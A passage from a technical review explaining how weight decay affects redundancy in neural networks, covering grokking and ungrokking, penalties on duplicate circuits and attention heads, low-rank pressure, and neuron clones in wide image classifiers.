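This account predicts that cleanup can be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until their accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%, which they called ungrokking. The collapse happened at almost exactly the same dataset size regardless of the decay strength, and similar reversals occurred on many other mathematical tasks.

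Ungrokking is a serious problem for the idea that weight decay removes redundant circuits. The rule already gave the right answer to every example in the subset, so a memorising circuit was redundant. Training still produced one, and the rule faded, because memorising a few hundred answers required smaller weights. Weight decay removes the less efficient circuit, and which one is less efficient depends on the data.

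Both circuits can persist near the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended training in semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy, which was 83% in one example. Others stayed at a plateau for millions of steps and then improved. One run on 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for 10 million steps, then reached 100% as the size of its weights suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues guessed that the network had finally learned a more efficient version of the rule. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the weaker circuit may disappear or only shrink, depending on how steeply a circuit's output grows with its weights.

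The critical size depends on the network's starting point as well as the task. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs could end at 70% test accuracy, but networks that already had the rule ended at that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues called the concept oversimplified for this reason. They also found that on small subsets, starting from the rule led to a lower training loss than starting from random weights. Training from scratch can therefore leave a network with a higher-loss solution simply because it never reaches a lower-loss one.

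It is also harder to rule out an effect of decay strength in networks trained from scratch. On addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised with a decay strength of 1 but did with a strength of 5. They suggested that memorising so few pairs incurs little penalty, so the networks need stronger decay to favour the general rule. Another possible explanation, from the theory of circuit efficiency, is that weaker decay only slows the change. At 40,000 steps, it would be impossible to tell whether a network would grok after a million steps or never.

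Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their theory is incomplete, since grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They suspected that gradient descent itself also pushes networks toward efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does.

### How many neurons cleanup removes

In the modular addition transformer, most neurons ended up helping to compute the rule. Merrill and colleagues found a far larger reduction on a task called sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, which the network has to identify. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, using weight decay.

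They measured how many neurons mattered by deleting those with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions changed. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the layer. Afterwards, they depended on six neurons in three of the five runs and on eight in the other two. The weights of these few neurons grew rapidly around the transition. Most of the other neurons had their weights shrink towards zero, so they were not intact copies that the test had failed to detect.

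This is the clearest case of cleanup leaving a small network behind, and the network's size fits the task. Three values of 1 or −1 have eight combinations, and the standard construction uses one neuron for each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons, and suspect the networks use variants of these two. A version with four neurons exists, but none of the five runs found it. A solution with fewer neurons does not always have smaller weights, so this is not necessarily a failure of weight decay.

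The difference from modular addition may also come from the loss. Merrill and colleagues used a loss that falls to zero once the network gets an example right by a fixed margin. The usual loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so more neurons can help reduce it. The tasks and optimisers also differed, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these differences matters most.

### From memorising neurons to periodic ones

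In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made memorised answers easier to identify by including false answers in the training data. They trained a fully connected network with 500 neurons on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97, and replaced 35% of the training answers with random numbers. The addition rule cannot produce those answers, so the network has to memorise them.

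Without weight decay, the network learned almost all of the false answers and still got nearly every unseen pair right. Doshi and colleagues then scored each neuron by how strongly its weights concentrated on one frequency, and the neurons fell into two groups. Deleting the low-scoring neurons destroyed the memory of the false answers but left accuracy on unseen pairs high. Deleting the high-scoring neurons had the opposite effect. The network had therefore stored the memorised answers and the rule in largely separate neurons.

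With strong decay, the network first learned both the rule and the false answers, then lost the false answers. Its training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65% because it was now giving the correct sums for the mislabelled pairs. Strong decay removed the memorising circuit even though it was not redundant, since nothing else could supply the false answers and losing them increased the training loss. Even stronger decay went on to destroy the rule as well, as the weights shrank towards zero and accuracy fell to chance.

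The neurons remained when the false answers disappeared. Doshi and colleagues found that the network with strong decay had hardly any low-scoring neurons and many more high-scoring ones. They concluded that decay turns memorising neurons into generalising ones, but they compared finished networks and did not follow individual neurons through training. The score also ignores the size of a neuron's weights, so a nearly dead neuron could still score highly. However, deleting high-scoring neurons from this network steadily increased the loss, so they did contribute to its performance.

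Addition modulo 97 has only 48 distinct frequencies, so many of the 500 neurons must share a frequency. Removing memorisation therefore left more neurons doing similar work. They may differ in phase and help cancel one another's errors, but if redundancy is defined as the number of neurons per frequency, weight decay increased it.

Width had a similar effect. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with between 500 and 10,000 neurons on the same kind of corrupted data, then deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the rule, starting with the lowest-scoring. Wider networks could lose a larger share of their neurons, but they also had to keep a larger number. Since the task was the same, the rule had spread over more neurons in the wider networks.

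Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tracked redundancy directly during training. They used a quantity called O-information, which compares the information in a group of variables with the information in its parts:

Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + sum over each variable of [H(that variable) − H(all the others)]

Here n is the number of variables and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. A positive Ω means that shared information dominates. For example, three coins that always land the same way give Ω = 1. If two coins are independent and the third shows whether they match, then Ω = −1. Any two of these coins are independent of each other, but together they determine the third, which Clauw and colleagues call synergy.

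They applied the measure to fully connected networks with 250 neurons on addition modulo 97. In the last phase of the run with weak weight decay, synergy fell and redundancy rose while test accuracy improved. With stronger decay, the network reached this phase sooner. They interpreted this change as compression, in which the network drops interactions it no longer needs.

This rise in redundancy goes against the expectation that it should fall during cleanup, but the measure is too coarse to show which kind of redundancy is rising. Clauw and colleagues sorted the neurons into ten groups with similar outputs and then compared the groups, so the measure would not count copies within a group. Shared information between groups could come from neurons with the same frequency and different phases, which the rule can use. They described the results as preliminary and tested only small networks on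 this one task.

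## What weight decay charges for a second copy

In the grokking networks, weight decay removed the stored answers because they needed larger weights than the rule did. A copy is exactly as efficient as the original, so weight decay works against it only if one strong part has smaller weights in total than two weak parts with the same combined output. The second premise of the argument, that removing a spare part lowers the weight penalty without raising the training loss, assumes that the one strong part does have smaller weights.

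### Circuits that give the same answers

Varma and colleagues proved a theorem about circuits that produce identical logits on the training data and share no weights. Each circuit has a strength w, which multiplies its logits, and a norm P, the size of its weights at strength 1. A circuit with a lower P is more efficient.

To make a circuit stronger, the network has to enlarge its weights. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. The power κ is the circuit's scaling exponent. In a chain of three ReLU layers without constant terms, for example, each layer contributes one factor of c, so doubling every weight makes the output eight times as large and κ is 3. Reaching strength w then means multiplying the weights by w^(1/κ), and the penalty on all the circuits together is proportional to

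sum over circuits of (w^(1/κ) × P)^q

where q is 2 for weight decay and 1 for the L1 penalty. The strengths that give the lowest total loss depend on whether κ or q is larger:

- If κ is at least q, every circuit that is less efficient than the best one has strength zero.
- If κ is below q, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P^(−qκ/(q − κ)).

The proof moves strength from one circuit to another. Because the circuits give the same logits, the training loss depends only on the sum of their strengths, so the move changes only the penalty. A circuit's penalty grows with its strength w as w^(q/κ). When κ is above q, each extra unit of strength adds less penalty than the one before, so the total penalty is lowest when the most efficient circuit has all the strength. When κ is below q, the first bit of strength in any circuit adds almost no penalty, and later units add more, so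 even an inefficient circuit is worth using a little. The total is then lowest when an extra unit would add the same penalty in every circuit. When κ equals q, each circuit has a fixed penalty per unit of strength, and the circuit with the lowest gets all of it.

In the simulation with two lookup tables, Varma and colleagues set the exponent κ to 1.2 and gave the memorising table twice the norm of the general one. Under the formula, the memorising table then has an eighth of the general table's strength. With κ at 1.8, it would have less than 1/250,000 of the general table's strength, so a κ just below 2 removes the memorising table almost completely.

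Real networks show some signs of this gradual sharing. Varma and colleagues trained modular addition networks on different amounts of data and compared how much the rule and the stored answers each added to the correct logit. The ratio rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude as the amount of data increased. That looks more like the case where κ is below 2 than a sudden switch. But their measure of each contribution is approximate, and two circuits in a one-layer transformer probably share weights, which the theorem does not cover.

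### Splitting one circuit into equal copies

The theorem removes only circuits that are less efficient than the best. When κ is at least q, it therefore doesn't say what happens to several circuits that tie for first place, and copies always tie. The penalty formula gives the answer. A single circuit of strength w has a penalty proportional to w^(q/κ) × P^q. If n copies share the work equally, each has strength w/n, and their total penalty is proportional to

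n × (w/n)^(q/κ) × P^q = n^(1 − q/κ) × w^(q/κ) × P^q

Splitting the circuit multiplies its penalty by n^(1 − q/κ). For two copies, this factor is:

| Scaling exponent κ | Weight decay (q = 2) | L1 penalty (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.68 |

Weight decay can therefore favour a second copy, make no difference to it or penalise it. The L1 penalty is stricter. At κ = 2, where weight decay gives one copy and two copies the same penalty, the L1 penalty is 41% higher for two. The effect grows with the number of copies. Under weight decay, the penalty for ten copies is a tenth of the penalty for one when κ is 1, but more than twice the penalty for one when κ is 3.

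The weight decay penalty falls as the split between two circuits becomes more uneven, and it is lowest when one circuit does all the work. At κ = 3, a 90/10 split has 1.15 times the penalty of a single circuit, compared with 1.26 times for an even split.

Plain gradient descent tends to move toward whichever arrangement of copies has the smaller weight penalty. Let s be the factor by which a copy's weights have grown, so that its output is proportional to s^κ. The training loss then increases s at a relative rate proportional to s^(κ − 2), while weight decay shrinks all copies at one common relative rate. At κ = 3, the larger copy grows faster and the gap widens. At κ = 1, the smaller copy catches up. At κ = 2, both change at the same relative rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. Adam rescales the gradients, so language models trained with it need not follow this pattern exactly.

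### The exponent of a real part

The penalty on copies also appears outside idealised circuits. In *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, Zhang and Wang (2022) studied a network that adds up the outputs of many separate L-layer ReLU subnetworks. They proved that training it with weight decay is equivalent to limiting the sum of the subnetworks' strengths, each raised to the power 2/L. Splitting one subnetwork into two half-strength copies multiplies its term in that sum by 2^(1 − 2/L), which is the same formula with κ equal to L. This factor is 1 for two-layer subnetworks and larger for deeper ones, so weight decay penalises copies only when the subnetwork has more than two layers.

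This result requires the subnetworks to have separate weights. A proof in *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) relies on the same condition. The total penalty there is the sum of the individual penalties because the parallel subnetworks share no hidden parameters.

Every neuron and head in a transformer reads from a stream that starts with the same embedding, and the same output matrix turns what they write into logits. Weight decay penalizes these shared weights only once, however many copies use them, so only a part's private weights count towards κ. A path through the embedding, one neuron and the output matrix uses four sets of weights, but only the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are its own. Its exponent is therefore 2, and a second copy doesn't increase the penalty. If the exponent were 4, a second copy would increase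 it by 41%.

For example, a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 1 has squared weights that sum to 2. Two neurons whose weights are all 0.707 each produce half the output, and their squared weights also sum to 2. Removing one and strengthening the other to compensate leaves this sum unchanged, so the second premise fails for copies of a ReLU neuron.

Many newer models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and with these a second copy can raise or lower the weight decay penalty. Shrinking the incoming weights of such a neuron changes the shape of its response as well as the size, so two exact copies must each keep their incoming weights at full size and halve only the outgoing ones. If F is the sum of the squared incoming weights and G the sum of the squared outgoing ones, the penalty is proportional to F + G for a single neuron and 2F + G/2 for two copies.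 The pair has a lower penalty only if F is less than half of G.

Attention heads are different again, because they have four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much a head attends to each position, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2026) shows that a layer with one head depends on these matrices only through two products, query times key and value times output. Each product has an exponent of 2, since doubling both of its matrices makes it four times as large.

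But only the value–output product scales what the head writes. A larger query–key product makes the head's attention sharper. A copy that writes half as much as the original therefore still needs full-size query and key matrices to attend to the same positions. Suppose that a head's squared weights sum to 10 for the query and key matrices and 10 for the value and output matrices, for a total of 20. If two copies each write half as much, their value and output matrices together still sum to 10, but their query and key matrices sum to 10 per copy, so the total is 30. Weight decay therefore works against an exact copy of a head unless the head spreads its attention evenly over all positions, which requires no query or key weights.

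Layer normalisation makes all these exponents approximate, because a transformer usually normalises the stream before each layer uses it. If a part contributes only a little to the stream, the divisor hardly changes when the part grows, so later layers receive almost the full increase. If the part contributes most of the stream, the divisor grows with it and cancels the increase, so its exponent, measured after normalisation, falls towards zero.

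### The case for identical heads

Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026), in *Flag Varieties*, reached the opposite conclusion about heads from a simpler model. They took two heads with query matrices Q₁ and Q₂, held the sum W = Q₁ + Q₂ fixed, and asked which pair has the smallest squared weights. Writing ‖Q‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix,

‖Q₁‖² + ‖Q₂‖² = ½‖W‖² + ½‖Q₁ − Q₂‖²

The first term on the right is fixed, and the second is zero only when the two matrices are equal. In this model, the weight decay penalty is therefore smallest when the heads are identical. This is the κ = 1 case of the copy cost, and the reduction is the same. Two equal halves incur half the penalty of one head that holds the entire sum.

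Xiao and colleagues call the result a toy-model insight, because it leaves out the other three matrices and the softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention. The fixed sum is also artificial, because a transformer adds its heads' outputs, not their query matrices, so the training loss doesn't keep the sum of those matrices fixed. If both heads must instead produce a given attention pattern, each needs a full-sized query–key product, and the second head increases the weight decay penalty.

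They also compared the directions that different heads' query matrices read from the residual stream, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical directions. The average overlap in GPT-2 small was 0.188, compared with 0.083 for random directions. In the newer Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.100, compared with 0.031 for random directions. The overlap was above the random level in every layer of both models, but matched it in an untrained GPT-2 small, so the extra overlap came from training.

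It is much harder to say whether weight decay caused the overlap. Xiao and colleagues did not compare models trained with different decay strengths or follow the overlap through training. Heads might also share directions because they use the same information from the stream. The average also doesn't show how many heads are near-copies, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. A layer of GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of heads, so an average of 0.188 could mean that all 66 overlap slightly, or that seven or eight are identical and the rest are unrelated.

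### Why weight decay removes weak directions

Weight decay has a better-established effect on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions with a nonzero gain. For a single matrix, the penalty alone does not favour a lower rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) points out that ordinary decay shrinks every gain by the same proportion, so it does not preferentially remove the small ones. It can still remove directions that the training loss does not maintain.

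The pressure is stronger when a network multiplies two matrices together. Suppose a direction has gain a in the first matrix and gain b in the second, so that its gain in the product is s = ab. The weight decay penalty on this direction is proportional to ½(a² + b²). For a given s, this expression has its minimum value, s, when a and b both equal √s. Weight decay on the two matrices therefore amounts to penalising the sum of the product's gains, known as the nuclear norm. Like the L1 penalty on weights, it tends to push small gains to zero.

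Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that this holds for any differentiable training loss. Every local minimum with the penalty on the two factors is also a local minimum with the penalty on the sum of gains, among matrices of the rank the factors allow. In idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference between the two penalties shrinks exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded, so the pressure on rank can begin long before training has settled.

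They also worked out the simple case of a linear network that learns to reproduce a target matrix. If the loss is half the squared error and λ is the strength of the penalty, a single matrix ends up with gains of s/(1 + λ), where s is the target gain. The product of two matrices ends up with gains of s − λ, or zero if λ is larger than s. The table shows both for λ = 0.5.

| Target gain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
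|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Product of two matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The single matrix keeps all five directions, while the product loses two. The network needs those two directions to match the target, so they are not redundant. Weight decay removes them because keeping them would reduce the training loss by less than it would increase the penalty.

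Attention heads contain this kind of product, but a lower rank does not mean that weight decay has produced the smallest form of a head. Karbevski and Mijoski show that in a layer with one head, one matrix in each product could do the job of both, with the other replaced by the identity matrix. They suggest that weight decay may prevent training from reaching this form. This is because a direction with gain s adds ½(1 + s²) to the penalty if one factor is the identity, which is never less than the s it adds when the factors are balanced. For a gain of 0.1, that is 0.505 instead of 0.1. Weight decay therefore favors two small matrices over one matrix and an identity, even though the second arrangement has half as many weights to learn.

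Some of this surplus is unnecessary. Karbevski and Mijoski trained small GPT-style models with every query matrix fixed as the identity. After they adjusted the scaling of the attention scores, a model with 117 million parameters matched a standard one with 124 million.

### Rank in trained networks

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the effect in language models with 125 million parameters, varying the decay strength only in the attention layers. They measured rank as the share of a matrix's gains, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of their sum. The rank of both products fell as decay got stronger, and even the usual strength of 0.1 gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay. They found the same pattern in a transformer trained to classify images.

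These models used AdamW. Kobayashi and colleagues could establish the link between AdamW's weight decay and the sum of gains only under simplifying assumptions, but the experiments suggest that it holds in practice. The released LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters also supports the link, because the two matrices in each product are almost perfectly balanced, as the argument predicts. This balance is good evidence that the pressure acts on large models, but it does not show how many directions the model lost, because the matrices could be balanced at any rank.

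A lower rank brought little benefit. With a decay strength of 0.1 in the MLP blocks, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 without decay in the attention layers, 11.67 with a strength of 0.1 there and 11.70 with 0.25. These differences are close to the variation between runs, though a strength of 0.1 in the attention layers gave the lowest perplexity at every setting for the MLP blocks.

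Newer results suggest the effect is weak at normal settings. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2-1B on 20 tokens per parameter with different decay strengths. Stronger decay again meant lower rank, but at the default of 0.1 the query–key and value–output products were both nearly full rank, as they were in the released OLMo-2-1B, which had much more training. At ten times the default strength, the rank of the query–key product fell by about half, while the value–output product kept nearly all its directions. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–output product barely changed up to a strength of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with the model's performance.

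Stronger decay lowered rank in both studies, but the size of the effect at 0.1 differed. The studies used different models, data and amounts of training, so it is unclear which of these accounts for the gap. Han and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to current language models, because their models were larger and their set-up more recent.

Developers could use stronger decay, but it can raise the validation loss, which is measured on text held back from training. When Han and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B on 140 tokens per parameter, this loss was 2.609 at a decay strength of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. With only 20 tokens per parameter, the best strength was 0.6. Models with stronger decay learned new tasks better in later training, so a developer might accept the higher loss.

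#### A second route to low rank

In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) found another way for weight decay to lower rank, which also works for single matrices. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example has rank at most 1, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Each step adds one such gradient, and weight decay shrinks everything that earlier steps added. After enough steps, the matrix is close to a sum of the last n gradients, which has rank at most nB.

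This limit is loose. Galanti and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 neurons per layer in batches of 6, with weight decay shrinking the weights by 0.16% per step. If an error of 30% of the matrix's size is allowed, the approximation needs only the last 1,200 or so steps, which limits the rank to about 7,100. The measured rank can be much lower. In several kinds of image classifier, it fell with stronger decay, smaller batches and higher learning rates. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on the rank.

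This limit barely constrains language models, because each token counts as a separate example for most weight matrices and a typical batch contains far more tokens than a matrix has directions. The argument also relies on plain gradient descent, whereas Adam's rescaling can turn a low-rank update into a full-rank one.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that stronger weight decay lowers rank, and that too much makes the weights collapse altogether. The paper suggests that a network can reduce the penalty by dropping weak directions while keeping the strong ones that matter most for the training loss.

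#### What ordinary decay leaves behind

Andriianov and colleagues replaced ordinary decay with one that subtracts about the same amount from every gain. Ordinary decay on two matrices puts this pressure on their product, but the new decay applies it to each matrix directly. They trained LLaMA-style models with up to 500 million parameters, then compressed them by removing weak directions. When they let validation loss rise by 4%, they could shrink the largest model by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14 after ordinary decay. Ordinary decay had evidently left many directions that a similar model could learn to do without.

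Andriianov and colleagues also tested this method on small networks trained on 3,000 images of handwritten digits, with 60% of the labels replaced at random. The networks memorised fewer of the false labels than with ordinary decay, and their accuracy on correctly labelled test images was up to 17.8 percentage points higher. Removing weak directions can therefore help remove memorised labels, at least when the labels are random and the training set is small.

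### Fewer directions and fewer copies

A lower rank does not mean fewer copies. A head that writes in a single direction with a gain of 1 in its value–output product could be replaced by two copies that each write in that direction with a gain of 0.5. The gains sum to 1 in both cases, so the pressure that removes weak directions from a head does not favor one copy over two. The second head adds to the penalty only through its extra query and key weights.

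Copies can even lower the rank of a weight matrix. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, their rows in the matrix are identical, and the second row adds nothing to the rank. A layer of 512 identical neurons would have an incoming matrix of rank 1. Rank can therefore fall during training because neurons are becoming more alike, and a researcher might mistake this for a loss of redundancy.

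The modular addition network's rule uses only ten directions in the neurons' output, but more than 400 neurons contribute to them, so you can't infer the number of neurons from the number of directions.

A researcher could look for copies among heads by placing two heads' value–output products side by side and measuring the rank of the combined matrix. If each head writes in 64 directions, the combined rank would be 128 if all the directions are independent and 64 if both heads write in the same ones. Kobayashi et al. and Han et al. measured the products within individual heads, so their results cannot show whether weight decay makes heads more or less alike. Even a combined rank of 64 would not prove that one head copies the other, because two heads can write in the same directions while attending to different words.

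## How weight decay can produce copies

The weight decay penalty is the same for two identical ReLU neurons that together compute a function as for one neuron that computes it alone, so it doesn't push a network to remove the duplicate. But this doesn't explain how the duplicate arises, since training starts from random weights and no two neurons begin alike. Ziyin (2024) proved in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* that weight decay can itself pull different neurons together until they are identical.

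### Averaging two neurons

Let a be the list of all the incoming and outgoing weights of one neuron, and b the same list for another neuron in its layer. The next layer adds up the neurons' outputs, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so swapping a and b changes neither the training loss nor the penalty. Now suppose that both neurons take the average weights, (a + b)/2. The sum of squared weights then falls by

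‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖(a + b)/2‖² = ½‖a − b‖²

This is positive unless the neurons were identical to begin with. The training loss may rise, because the two neurons may have been doing different things. If the penalty is γ times the sum of squared weights, averaging lowers the total loss whenever

γ > (rise in training loss) / (½‖a − b‖²)

Three parts of Ziyin's theorem matter here:

- Two identical neurons receive identical gradients, so gradient descent never separates them.
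- For any two different neurons, there is a decay strength above which averaging them lowers the total loss.
- There is a decay strength above which the two neurons are identical at every minimum of the total loss.

For example, suppose two ReLU neurons read the inputs x₁ and x₂. The first has incoming weights 1 and 0.2, the second has 1 and −0.2, and both have an outgoing weight of 1. When both neurons are active, the x₂ terms cancel and the outputs add up to 2x₁. Changing both neurons' incoming weights to 1 and 0 makes them identical and gives the same sum, but lowers the total of their squared weights from 4.08 to 4. So if both neurons are active on every training example, any amount of weight decay favours the identical pair.

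If x₂ is sometimes large enough to switch one neuron off, the original pair computes something that the identical pair cannot. Suppose averaging raises the training loss by 0.01. It would then lower the total loss only if the decay strength γ exceeded 0.01/0.08 = 0.125. With γ at 0.001, averaging lowers the total loss only if it raises the training loss by less than 0.00008. At ordinary strengths, weight decay should therefore merge only neurons whose differences hardly matter on the training data.

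Once two neurons are identical, weight decay has no further effect on how many there are, and the two are hard to separate again. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, started a two-layer ReLU network with some of its hidden neurons identical and trained it on MNIST images of handwritten digits. The network stayed stuck and behaved like a smaller network throughout training. They then changed the penalty so that each weight decayed towards its own small random value instead of zero. This gives every neuron a different target, so swapping two neurons changes the total loss. With this change, the number of identical neurons at the start no longer affected the final training loss.

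#### Noise can have the same effect

Ziyin showed that the noise from training on random batches can push neurons towards becoming identical even without weight decay. When two neurons are already nearly identical, each training step multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends on the batch.

Suppose the factor is 1.5 for half of the batches and 0.6 for the other half. The average factor is 1.05, so training on all the data at once would slowly push the neurons apart. But one batch of each kind multiplies the difference between them by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. After 100 steps, the difference typically shrinks to about half a percent of its original size. In general, the difference shrinks to zero if the average logarithm of the factor is negative, which is more likely with a high learning rate, small batches or noisy data. This calculation assumes the rest of the network is changing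 slowly.

### Identical neurons and dead neurons

Two neurons whose weights are all zero are also identical, so the theorem might only describe neurons that weight decay has removed. This is often true of the third part. Ziyin's proof uses a decay strength so high that the total loss has a single minimum. If the two neurons differed at that minimum, swapping them would produce a second one, so they must be identical.

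The same reasoning can show that the neurons' weights are all zero. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang give the example of a neuron that uses tanh, a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. Flipping the signs of all the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged, because the two sign changes cancel. If there is only one minimum, flipping the signs must also leave the weights unchanged, which is possible only if they are all zero. At such a high decay strength, tanh neurons are identical because none of them contributes anything to the output.

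But identical weights need not be zero. Ziyin's counterexample has two weights and the total loss

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²)

At the minimum, both weights equal 1/(2 + γ), which is never zero. If γ is 1, each weight is one third. The output is the sum of the two weights, so its scaling exponent is 1. With that exponent, the copy-cost formula gives two copies half the penalty of one.

A ReLU neuron has an exponent of 2, and the result is less clear. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive an input of 1 and should together output 1, with squared error as the training loss. At first, one neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the other is dead. The table compares some arrangements for γ = 0.3.

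| Arrangement | Training loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron with output 1, one dead | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of these two neurons | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| One neuron with output 0.7, one dead | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Two identical neurons with output 0.35 each | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Both neurons dead | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By the theorem, the average has a lower total than the starting arrangement for any γ above 0.25. But shrinking the working neuron lowers the total further, to exactly that of the best identical pair, so weight decay doesn't turn one working neuron into two. Once γ reaches 1, the total is lowest when both neurons are dead.

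Weight decay is most likely to produce copies when both neurons already contribute and the differences between them have little effect on the training loss. If their joint contribution reduces the loss by less than the penalty it adds, weight decay shrinks both neurons' weights toward zero.

### Correlated neurons in an image classifier

Ziyin looked for this effect in ResNet18, a standard image classifier with about 10 million weights. The training data was CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of ten kinds of object. One network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with a decay strength of 0.001, and another trained without decay. Ziyin measured the correlations between the 128 neurons in a layer near the output, using 2,000 images left out of training.

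With weight decay, the neurons formed blocks whose activations rose and fell together, which was very rare without it. The blocks also appeared in the neurons' inputs before the activation function, so that function did not cause them.

This matches the theorem's prediction but doesn't prove that the neurons were copies. Correlation ignores size, so a neuron with weights ten times as large as another's can still correlate with it perfectly. Weight decay also lowers rank, and neurons in a layer with few independent signals are often correlated. Comparing the neurons' weights directly would be a stricter test.

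There is better evidence that the symmetry between neurons contributes to low rank. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang trained four-layer networks on MNIST and found that strong weight decay reduced accuracy and left the first layer's output with few independent directions. When they removed the symmetry with the random decay targets, the output kept many more directions. They measured rank but did not count copies.

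### Clones in wide networks

The clones in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* are the clearest case of redundancy that depends on weight decay. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues trained image classifiers of different widths and studied the last hidden layer. They kept a random subset of its neurons, set the others to zero and measured the network's error without retraining. They repeated this for 500 random subsets of each size.

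| Task | Neurons in the layer | Neurons in a clone |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 512 | about 50 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | 512 | about 100 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 1,024 | about 200 |
| ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs | 8,192 | no clones found |

On the first three tasks, a random subset of this size still classified almost every training image correctly. The MNIST layer therefore has room for about ten separate clones, and the two CIFAR layers for about five each. In layers wider than the minimum, the number of clones grew in proportion to the width.

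Doimo and colleagues also checked that each clone carried nearly all the layer's information. A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer from one clone almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. Once the number of neurons exceeded the size of one clone, quadrupling it roughly halved the gap between the network's test error and that of a large group of networks voting together, as expected from averaging independent noise.

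A layer can have clones even if no two of its neurons are copies. Suppose that 500 neurons form ten blocks of 50 identical neurons. A random subset of 100 will almost always include some from every block, so it can replace the full layer. If instead each of the 500 neurons carries its own random mixture of ten signals, a random subset of 100 will again recover all ten, although no two neurons are alike. Ziyin's theorem would help explain the first arrangement but not the second.

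#### What happens without weight decay

Doimo and colleagues tested the role of weight decay by training the same wide CIFAR-10 network without it. The remaining errors in the linear reconstruction stayed strongly correlated throughout training, and the test error of the subsets no longer followed the averaging pattern. DenseNet40, a second architecture, gave the same result. Both networks were wide enough to form clones, so width alone was not enough to produce them.

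This is good evidence that weight decay can increase redundancy, but it doesn't show that more decay always produces more clones. Doimo and colleagues compared no decay with only one strength, 0.0005, which they chose because it worked well. Much stronger decay might remove the clones, as it removes other useful parts of a network.

The width of the other layers also mattered. Widening only the last layer of a narrow CIFAR-10 network left its test error about the same. In a different experiment, the last layer was fixed at 128 neurons and the earlier layers were widened. Clones appeared in the last layer, and 16 neurons were enough to fit nearly all the training data.

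#### Zero training error

Clones also seem to appear only in networks that fit their training data perfectly. On ImageNet, even the widest network misclassified about 8% of the training images, and a random half of its 8,192 final neurons could not reproduce the whole layer. Doimo and colleagues concluded that the network was too small to store everything it needed more than once.

That explanation is plausible, but the ImageNet networks also used weaker decay (0.00004, less than a tenth of the strength in the CIFAR-10 experiments), so the comparison cannot separate the effects of weaker decay and imperfect training. The CIFAR-10 run is better evidence because its clones developed as the training error approached zero while the decay strength stayed fixed.

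In that run, the errors in the linear reconstruction became steadily less correlated until about epoch 160, when the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, random subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, while subsets of 64 levelled off slightly above it. By epoch 180 the clones were complete, and the test error had stopped improving.

The full network already made no training errors at epoch 160, yet further training over those 20 epochs made more of its neurons dispensable. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100 between epochs 150 and 185, while the test error fell from 19.4% to 17.65%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that longer training removes redundancy.

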